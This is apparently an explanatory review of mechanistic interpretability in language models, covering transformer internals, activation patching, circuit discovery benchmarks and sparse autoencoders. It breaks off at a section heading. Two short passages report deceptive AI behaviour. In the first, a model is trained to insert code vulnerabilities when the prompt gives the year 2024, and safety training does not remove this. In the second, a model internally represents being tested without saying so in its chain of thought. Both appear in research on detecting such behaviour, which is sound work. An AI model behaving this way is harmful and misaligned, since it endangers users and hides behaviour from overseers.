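# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: explaining what they do, estimating their uncertainty and improving them

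## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what does it look at inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain which internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour, and how. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text by predicting one word or piece of a word after another. Engineers design the training process, but not the method the trained model uses to reach an answer. That method results from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, and the model works whether or not anyone knows what the numbers do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) described the field as an attempt to reverse engineer the model's computations, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code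 from a compiled program.

Researchers studying an artificial network have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number in the network while it runs, change any of them, and run it again. But the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The prompt "Beats Music is owned by", used in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), is enough to show the parts of a transformer. The correct continuation is "Apple".

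A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually make one token and rarer names several, so that "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". GPT-2, one of the two older models in that study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens; Solar Open 2, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), has 196,608. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix and gets back a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Solar Open 2). This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. From there on, every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it:

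x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what that layer's attention heads add, and m(ℓ) is what its MLP adds.

Attention heads move information between positions, and nothing else in the model does. For each position a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

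weight of j for i = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position i. If a head at "by" puts most of its weight on "Music", part of what the stream holds at "Music" ends up at "by". Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head moves information from (queries and keys) and what it moves (values and the output matrix) are separable questions, which makes heads easier to study than they first appear.

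The MLP layer works on each position by itself:

m = W_out σ(W_in x′)

where x′ is the stream after attention has added its part, and σ is a simple nonlinear function; the original transformer used one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of σ(W_in x′) is the activation of one neuron. A neuron has a row of input weights, which fix the patterns that switch it on, and a column of output weights, which go into the stream in proportion to how strongly it is on.

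After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This yields one logit per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model needs the earlier layers because the final token alone provides little information about what comes next. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a transformer with no layers, which can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Such a model would be very poor at predicting "Apple" from "by".

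Because each layer only adds to the stream, the logit for "Apple" splits into a sum. Write u for the part of the unembedding matrix that belongs to "Apple". Leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector,

logit(Apple) = u · x(0) + Σ u · a(ℓ) + Σ u · m(ℓ)

so a researcher can work out how much each attention and MLP layer contributed directly to the answer. The sum covers only what the layers added at the final position, though. Anything the model computed at "Music" arrives there through an attention head, and a component with a tiny direct contribution may still be indispensable.

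The matrices in this account are the model's weights, which stay the same for every prompt. The vectors, attention patterns and neuron values are its activations, which the model computes afresh for each text. The weights must somehow store the fact that Apple owns Beats Music, but only the activations represent the fact that this particular prompt concerns ownership. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama-3.1-70B as having 80 layers with 64 heads and 28,672 neurons in each, which makes 5,120 heads and about 2.3 million neurons. Newer designs vary these parts. Solar Open 2 keeps the residual stream but sends each token through only a few of 320 alternative MLP blocks, so it uses 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters for each token.

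### What the parts do with "Beats Music"

Knowing a model's parts does not explain how it produces the answer. Geva and colleagues investigated this by disabling parts of GPT-2 and GPT-J, testing each model on about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly when intact.

They first blocked attention from the final position to the subject (here "Beats Music") over a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which carry the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. They then examined the last subject token. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words ranked highest when they decoded its vector came from Wikipedia passages about the subject; for "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Removing the output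 of early MLP layers at that token reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention output reduced it by less than 30%. In 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer added an update to the final position whose top word was the model's eventual answer. Together, these results indicate that early MLP layers gather facts about the subject at its last token, the relation reaches the final position, and attention heads in higher layers extract the fact that matches the relation.

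This is a good example of what the field counts as an explanation, and of how provisional one can be. About a third of the prompts showed no such attention update. Later, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced the first stage to early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models but to early attention layers in models based on Qwen. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied prompts that begin with a date, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. In four newer models, it found that the year affects the answer through two parallel routes. The year alters the vector at the player's name in the early-to-middle layers, and from the middle layers onward the final position also takes in the year directly. Most prompts use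 both routes. The three-stage account therefore seems roughly right for a fact with a single answer, but incomplete when the model has to select among several.

### Features, circuits and the two basic operations

Explanations like these use features as units. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

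A single neuron often responds to more than one feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attributed such cases to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons or of residual-stream entries. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, with values (3, 1), and a feature had the direction (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the feature is the dot product, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding twice the direction to the stream gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the strength by 2, to 4.6. If the direction represents the feature, the model's behaviour should change accordingly.

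In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this picture as a useful approximation that fails in some settings, since some features have curved or otherwise nonlinear shapes. They also caution that, although researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, this doesn't show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

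A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a task. Elhage and colleagues found the standard example, which needs two attention heads, in a very small model. Given a text that contains "Mr Dursley" and later breaks off at "Mr D", the model has to continue with "urs". One head records, at each token, which token came before it, so the position of "urs" contains the information that "D" preceded it. A head in the next layer, called an induction head, uses this information to attend from the new "D" to the position of "urs" and raises the logit of "urs".

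Nearly all of this work relies on reading a model's internal states and changing them. Researchers read a state by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. They change a state by, for instance, deleting a component's output or copying in an activation from another run (activation patching), and then observe the effect. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only a change can show that the model uses it.

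### How this differs from other ways of studying a model

People usually assess a model by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. This is quick and easy, and it is enough for many purposes, but two models can give identical answers on every test while computing them differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails on other inputs. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple probes on the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This is encouraging, although the researchers knew what they were looking for.

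Saliency maps and similar methods highlight the parts of an input that most influence the output, often by computing how much a small change to each pixel or word would change the output. For the Beats Music prompt, a good map would presumably highlight "Beats Music" and "owned", but it would not show that early MLP layers collect facts about the company or that later heads select one. Some of these methods have a more basic defect: their maps barely depend on the model's parameters.

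Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but this text is itself output and can leave out things that affected the answer. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of research from May and June 2026, mentions a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In that audit, a method for translating activations into text revealed signs that the model represented itself as being under test, though it had not written this down.

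### From image models to language models

People studied the insides of neural networks before this field had a name. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image model detect edges and the deeper layers detect more complex patterns. Others soon found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or line length. Olah's group, then at OpenAI, turned such observations into a research programme. Their paper *Zoom In* made three claims, which it labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models.

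Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. They showed that the images that excite these neurons contain curves, that the response passes from one neuron in the family to the next as an image is rotated, and that the weights feeding each neuron implement a recognisable method for finding a curve. They also set weights by hand according to that method and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They said they had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

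*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in this period to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which dominated work on image models but were increasingly doubted. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Elhage and colleagues started with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. They reported much less success with MLP layers, which hold many of the parameters in a full-sized model. By March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) were tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

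In natural language processing, however, an interpretability community had been training probes and analysing neurons and attention since about 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers often reinvented its methods. Partly as a result, "mechanistic" now has several meanings. The narrow technical sense covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad sense covers any study of a model's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe two cultural uses, in which the word refers to a particular group of researchers or, more loosely, to interpretability as a whole.

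Reviewers of the field have not settled on a single definition of mechanistic interpretability. Rai and colleagues use a broad one. Barez and colleagues require that the work examine a model's internals and make a causal claim backed by intervention, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires that an explanation be falsifiable. Some researchers would go further and accept only a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude the induction head account, which doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeated pattern. A probe that identifies deceptive answers is a mechanistic result under Rai and colleagues' definition, but Barez and colleagues would count it only if someone altered the direction the probe found and the model's behaviour changed.

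### What the field is for

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists scientific discovery among its aims. A network that predicts protein structures better than any hand-designed tool presumably represents something about proteins that biologists don't know, and they might learn it by studying the network's internals. In one small case, researchers analysed the internals of a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found that it used a method based on Fourier transforms.

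The other aims are closer to engineering. Sharkey and colleagues want to predict how a model will act in untested situations and which abilities it will acquire during training. They want to improve its behavior by editing its parameters or internal mechanisms. They also want assurance, which includes monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning and having grounds to trust it where mistakes have serious consequences.

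In keeping with these aims, they define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. This standard is demanding and useful because even a satisfying explanation of a circuit must have a practical use to meet it. Much remains to be shown by this standard. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this.

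## How do researchers find the parts of a model that cause a behaviour?

Researchers find the parts of a model that cause a behaviour by altering what one component contributes and measuring how the output changes. Nearly every method for locating a behaviour is either a version of this experiment or an attempt to predict its result without the computation needed to run it.

### Ablation and activation patching

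The simplest method is ablation. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one component's output with zeros, lets the later layers compute as usual, and checks how much worse the answer gets. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may rely on a component's typical output even when that output contains nothing about the particular prompt, so zeroing it can make the answer worse for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over many prompts, which removes only what varies between prompts.

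Both kinds are blunt. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations reflect that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an ablation will hurt the answer if the component matters for any of these. Activation patching lets the researcher pick one of them, by comparing two prompts that differ only in that respect:

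1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt, "The Louvre is in", and note the output.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the copy saved from the clean run. Everything downstream then recomputes.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

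This finds components that deal with the landmark. If the altered prompt is "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure finds components that deal with the language. So a patching result is always about the difference between two prompts, and components that treat both prompts alike stay invisible, however much the answer depends on them. (Meng and colleagues, who used patching to locate facts before editing them, did without a second prompt and added random noise to the clean one. This has gone out of use, partly because the result depends heavily on the amount of noise.)

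The usual measure is a logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". To compare results across prompts, researchers put it on a common scale:

normalised effect = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the altered run and 2.5 after the patch. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so patching this one activation closes three quarters of the gap between the two runs. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 1. Scores can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes, because a patch can overshoot the clean run or push the output the wrong way. The choice of measure also affects the findings. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP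 outputs in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

Researchers can copy activations in either direction between the clean and altered runs. Putting clean activations into the altered run ("denoising") tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting altered activations into the clean run ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give two tiny circuits where the tests disagree. In the first, component C responds only when A and B are both right, so restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. In the second, C responds when either is right, so restoring A alone is enough, but corrupting A alone does no harm. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit.

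### Following a path, and a cheaper estimate

Patching an early head changes everything after it, so a large effect doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through another head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to distinguish these cases. To test the path from a sender to a receiver, they run the model on the clean and altered prompts and save the activations. They then rerun the clean prompt with the sender's output taken from the altered prompt and every other head held at its clean value, and record the receiver's input. In a last clean run, they give the receiver this input and recompute everything after it. Any change in the answer must come from the sender's effect on the receiver that doesn't pass through another head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised the technique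 into a formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located.

These experiments are exact, but they take a lot of compute. Activation patching takes one forward pass per component for every pair of prompts, and path patching takes more, because there are many more paths than components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculated that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, which is too many to patch one at a time.

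Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure changes as each activation changes:

estimated effect = (altered activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation

This needs two forward passes to get the two sets of activations and one backward pass to get the gradients, regardless of the number of components. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activations, and Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which this assumption hides important components.

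One situation arises in attention, because attention weights flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose a weight follows the standard S-shaped logistic curve, and the altered prompt would lower the underlying score from 7 to −3. The weight would fall from 0.999 to 0.047. But the curve's slope at 7 is only about 0.0009, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.009. The other situation is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 5 to the logit difference directly and takes away 4.5 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.5. If the estimate of the second part is 10% too high, the estimated effect is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, and the component drops down the ranking.

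Their corrected version, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly before applying the gradient. It also repeats the backward pass with each layer's gradient switched off in turn, to reveal effects that would otherwise cancel out. They tested it on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Researchers can check the top-ranked components with real patching to find any that the method wrongly ranks high. Those it wrongly ranks low are harder to catch, but patching random groups of the remaining components gives a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be. Another common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the altered and the clean input.

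### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads that is weak by current standards. To their knowledge, their work was the largest attempt until then to reverse engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. The circuit is an early result, but researchers still try new methods on it.

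The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argued that the model does roughly this, using 26 attention heads. For the altered prompts, they put three unrelated names into the same sentence, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated.

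Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching from each head to the logits, they found three heads in the late layers that favour the right name. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy what they attend to. When the researchers fed a name through one of them, the name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then found four heads that affect the queries of these three, and continued towards the input.

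| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repeat by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the final position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
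| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers stop working |

Some of this is fairly tidy and some is not. Three of the duplicate token and induction heads have blurred attention patterns and fit their class only loosely. Wang and colleagues could only speculate about the negative name movers, which perhaps protect the model from being confidently wrong. ("S" stands for the subject, "John".)

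They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid or its position, by copying in activations from sentences that changed one and kept the other. Replacing the name with a random one lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, while swapping the positions lowered it to −0.99, meaning the model gave "John" the higher probability. Both signals affect the output, but position has the larger effect. It was surprising that induction heads supply a pointer to a place in the text here, because in the "Mr Dursley" example they copy a token forward.

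To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues disabled all three known ones at once. Surprisingly, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Four closely resemble name movers, and the rest do a mixture of things. The researchers suggest that the cause may be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

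Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of how good the resulting account is. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit alone, with every other head's output replaced by its mean.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's score of 3.56.

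A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should damage the circuit and the full model equally, so the score |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If the circuit leaves out a backup part of the model, some removals will damage the circuit more than the model. The scores were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

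A circuit meets the minimality criterion if, for each head, there is some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head along with K changes the circuit's performance compared with removing K alone. Every head passed, though for some the change was as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

The completeness failure is serious, and it shows how little a good faithfulness score can mean. A cruder circuit of 13 heads, with no backups and no negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. It was more faithful than the circuit of 26 heads, and much easier to prove incomplete. (In the worst-case search, the two did about equally badly.)

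Wang and colleagues had more success with a prediction that, if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, text that repeats both names should confuse it. When an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" came before the one in which John gives something away, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this without the circuit. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although the model cannot do the task if all of those after the first are removed together.

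### One framework for these experiments

Patching has a standard interpretation in causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Here the cause is the change of prompt, the outcome is the logit difference, and the mediator is the component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to survey the field, sorting studies by the kind of mediator they use and how they search for it.

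Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the altered one, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output on a when component M takes the value it has on a′. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, match the two directions of patching to two standard quantities:

natural indirect effect (noising) = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

pure indirect effect (denoising) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

In the earlier example, the total effect of changing the prompt was 4 − (−2) = 6 and the pure indirect effect was 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5, which gave the score of 4.5/6 = 0.75. Suppose that noising the same component lowers the clean run's value only from 4 to 3, so that its natural indirect effect is 1. The two indirect effects would be equal if the component's influence did not depend on the rest of the model. The gap between them means that other parts of the model compensate when the component is noised.

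The backup heads are an example of this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising gives the backup name movers in GPT-2 small a score of 0.74 and the primary ones 0.14, which reverses their order of importance. When they held later components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But the same precaution lowered their method's scores on GPT-2 and Llama when they searched for circuits automatically, so it isn't a general fix. Patching one component at a time also misses some interactions altogether. For one idealised family of models, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculated that it misses 30% of the dimensions along which the models can vary when they have two components, and 71% when they have five.

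### Automating the search

Researchers needed many hand-designed experiments to trace the indirect-object circuit. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated part of this work with a procedure that goes through a model's connections and prunes those the task does not need. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) groups the many successors into three families. The first runs the model with each component patched, which is reliable but slow. The second uses gradients, which are fast but can miss things. The third trains a mask, a set of weights that sets how much of each component to keep, to preserve the model's answer with as few components as possible. Mask training considers many components together but is often unstable.

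For years, researchers tested their new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers four kinds of task (identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each prompt comes with a fixed altered version, and a hidden test set guards against tuning methods to the answers.

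A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. For each circuit, MIB replaces everything outside it with its value on the altered prompt and computes faithfulness as the normalised effect defined above. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. MIB then plots faithfulness against circuit size and summarises the curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. CPR therefore rewards finding parts that help the model answer correctly, while CMD rewards reproducing the model's behaviour, which includes finding parts that hold it back.

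On CMD, random circuits scored about 0.7. The best methods scored 0.01 or less for Llama on indirect objects and arithmetic, but did worse on the harder science questions, at 0.18. Gradient estimates between pairs of components, improved with integrated gradients, did best overall. They sometimes beat the exact patching they approximate. For example, on indirect objects in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49 and the estimates scored 0.02. This may be because Mueller and colleagues gave exact patching fewer examples, as it was so slow. It was too slow to run on the two larger models at all.

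Later entries improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in the competition reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on indirect objects by averaging several methods. The best earlier baseline, exact patching, scored 2.30. Another team did well on CMD, partly by discarding connections that help on some samples of the data and hurt on others. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns one score per component. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, keeps about that many of the top-scoring components, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the answer, so a single run yields good circuits at every size.

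A CPR of 5.6, when the full model scores 1, means that the circuits prefer the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR, and add that it gives too much weight to large circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then compared the released circuits of the same method, the leaderboard's winner, with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. On 1 − CMD, where a perfect total would be 12, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and the leaderboard's winner scored 1.0. If the goal is to explain what the model does, the ranking by 1 − CMD seems more relevant.

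JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together and learns which sets matter, to catch interactions that single patches miss. Averaged over five tasks and three models, its standard settings did only slightly better than exact patching of one head at a time, scoring 0.65 against 0.64 on how much damage removing the circuit does and tying at 0.59 on faithfulness. Its clearer advantage is speed on larger models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, while exact patching took 97 minutes.

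Other methods change the search itself. *IBCircuit* (2026) injects noise into components and looks for the smallest set that still carries the information the task needs. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove connections. The trained agent finds circuits for behaviours it did not see in training, whereas earlier methods start a new search for each behaviour.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which differs most from patching because it finds circuits without intervening on the model. It records activations over many prompts and uses regression to predict each component from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets weak links to zero. On 17 small test transformers, 16 of them synthetic, its circuits differed from the known ones by 3.16 connections on average. The leading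 gradient method was slightly more accurate, at 2.98, but took 49.1 seconds per case, against 16.3 for CircuitLasso. The time saved grows with the size of the model. In Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to search one layer for the learned features behind a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, while a method based on patching took 908.

The drawback of regression is that it finds correlations. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occur in the same sentences of the dataset. Such a link is a hypothesis about the mechanism until someone tests it by intervening. Yin and colleagues used ablation to test their GPT-2 circuits as a whole, and these performed about as well as circuits found by patching.

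## Should a model be read neuron by neuron, or through learned features?

A list of the components behind a behaviour explains little until we know what each component computes. The natural way to find out what an MLP neuron computes is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Often they seem to share nothing, as with the neuron in *Zoom In* that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation of this example, which is that, as far as anyone can tell, no underlying feature unites cats and cars, and the neuron just ended up representing two unrelated features.

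From 2023, much of the field treated neurons as the wrong units and trained a second network to find better ones, called learned features. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this had been a mistake, or at least premature. If they are right, much of the work would become simpler, because learned features take a lot of compute to find and only approximate the model, whereas neurons are exact and need no extra training to find.

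People in this debate often confuse polysemanticity with superposition. Polysemanticity is the observation that many neurons fire strongly on several unrelated concepts, while superposition is a hypothesis about how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, warns against equating the two. A neuron might also look polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the observer lacks. A commenter on the post imagines a component that measures entropy. Its reading would rise when a gas warmed up and also when two gases mixed, and anyone who had never heard of entropy would think it was tracking two unrelated things.

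### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer gives each feature a direction, and its activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In the notation of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁ is the strength of the first feature and W₁ is its direction. If the directions have length 1 and are all at right angles, the dot product of the activation with W₁ recovers x₁ exactly. But a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that needs more features than this uses directions that are not all at right angles, so the dot products recover the strengths only approximately.

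The simplest case has three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should have been 0. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the error, so two dimensions have stored three features perfectly. When features occur together, this stops working:

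| True strengths | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two equally strong features are active together, each is recovered at half strength. If one is half as strong as the other, it disappears, and three equally strong features cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. That share rises to about a third if each is active on 30% of inputs.

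A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many directions with much smaller overlaps. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay account of the idea, describes a small network that Anthropic made to store 400 features in only 30 neurons. If large models work this way, a single neuron takes part in many features and reading it alone will mostly be confusing, so researchers have to recover the features' directions first.

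### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover them. It takes in an activation x and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary that is much longer than x:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here f holds one strength per dictionary entry, the columns of W_dec are the directions of the features, and the two b's are learned offsets. Training minimises

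‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and λ sets its strength. The columns of W_dec usually have a fixed length, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to compensate. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. Training has to find a set of directions of which only a few are needed to reconstruct each activation, and researchers hope that the model uses these same directions.

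The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong features are. Suppose one feature is active alone, with true strength a, and the SAE estimates its strength as f. Training minimises (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the estimate is too low by λ/2. Several of the main variants are attempts to avoid this. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength. Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, the loss of broad features in large dictionaries, by training nested dictionaries and requiring the smaller ones to reconstruct the activation on their own.

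An SAE describes a state of the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore stand in for the layer when researchers trace a computation across layers, and each of its features acts like a neuron that is easier to interpret.

Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 made SAEs widely known. The largest of its three SAEs had 34 million features, though nearly two thirds never became active. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge. This was the first good evidence that the method could work on a commercial model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, lets anyone try the method, with SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma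 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Faults in the dictionaries

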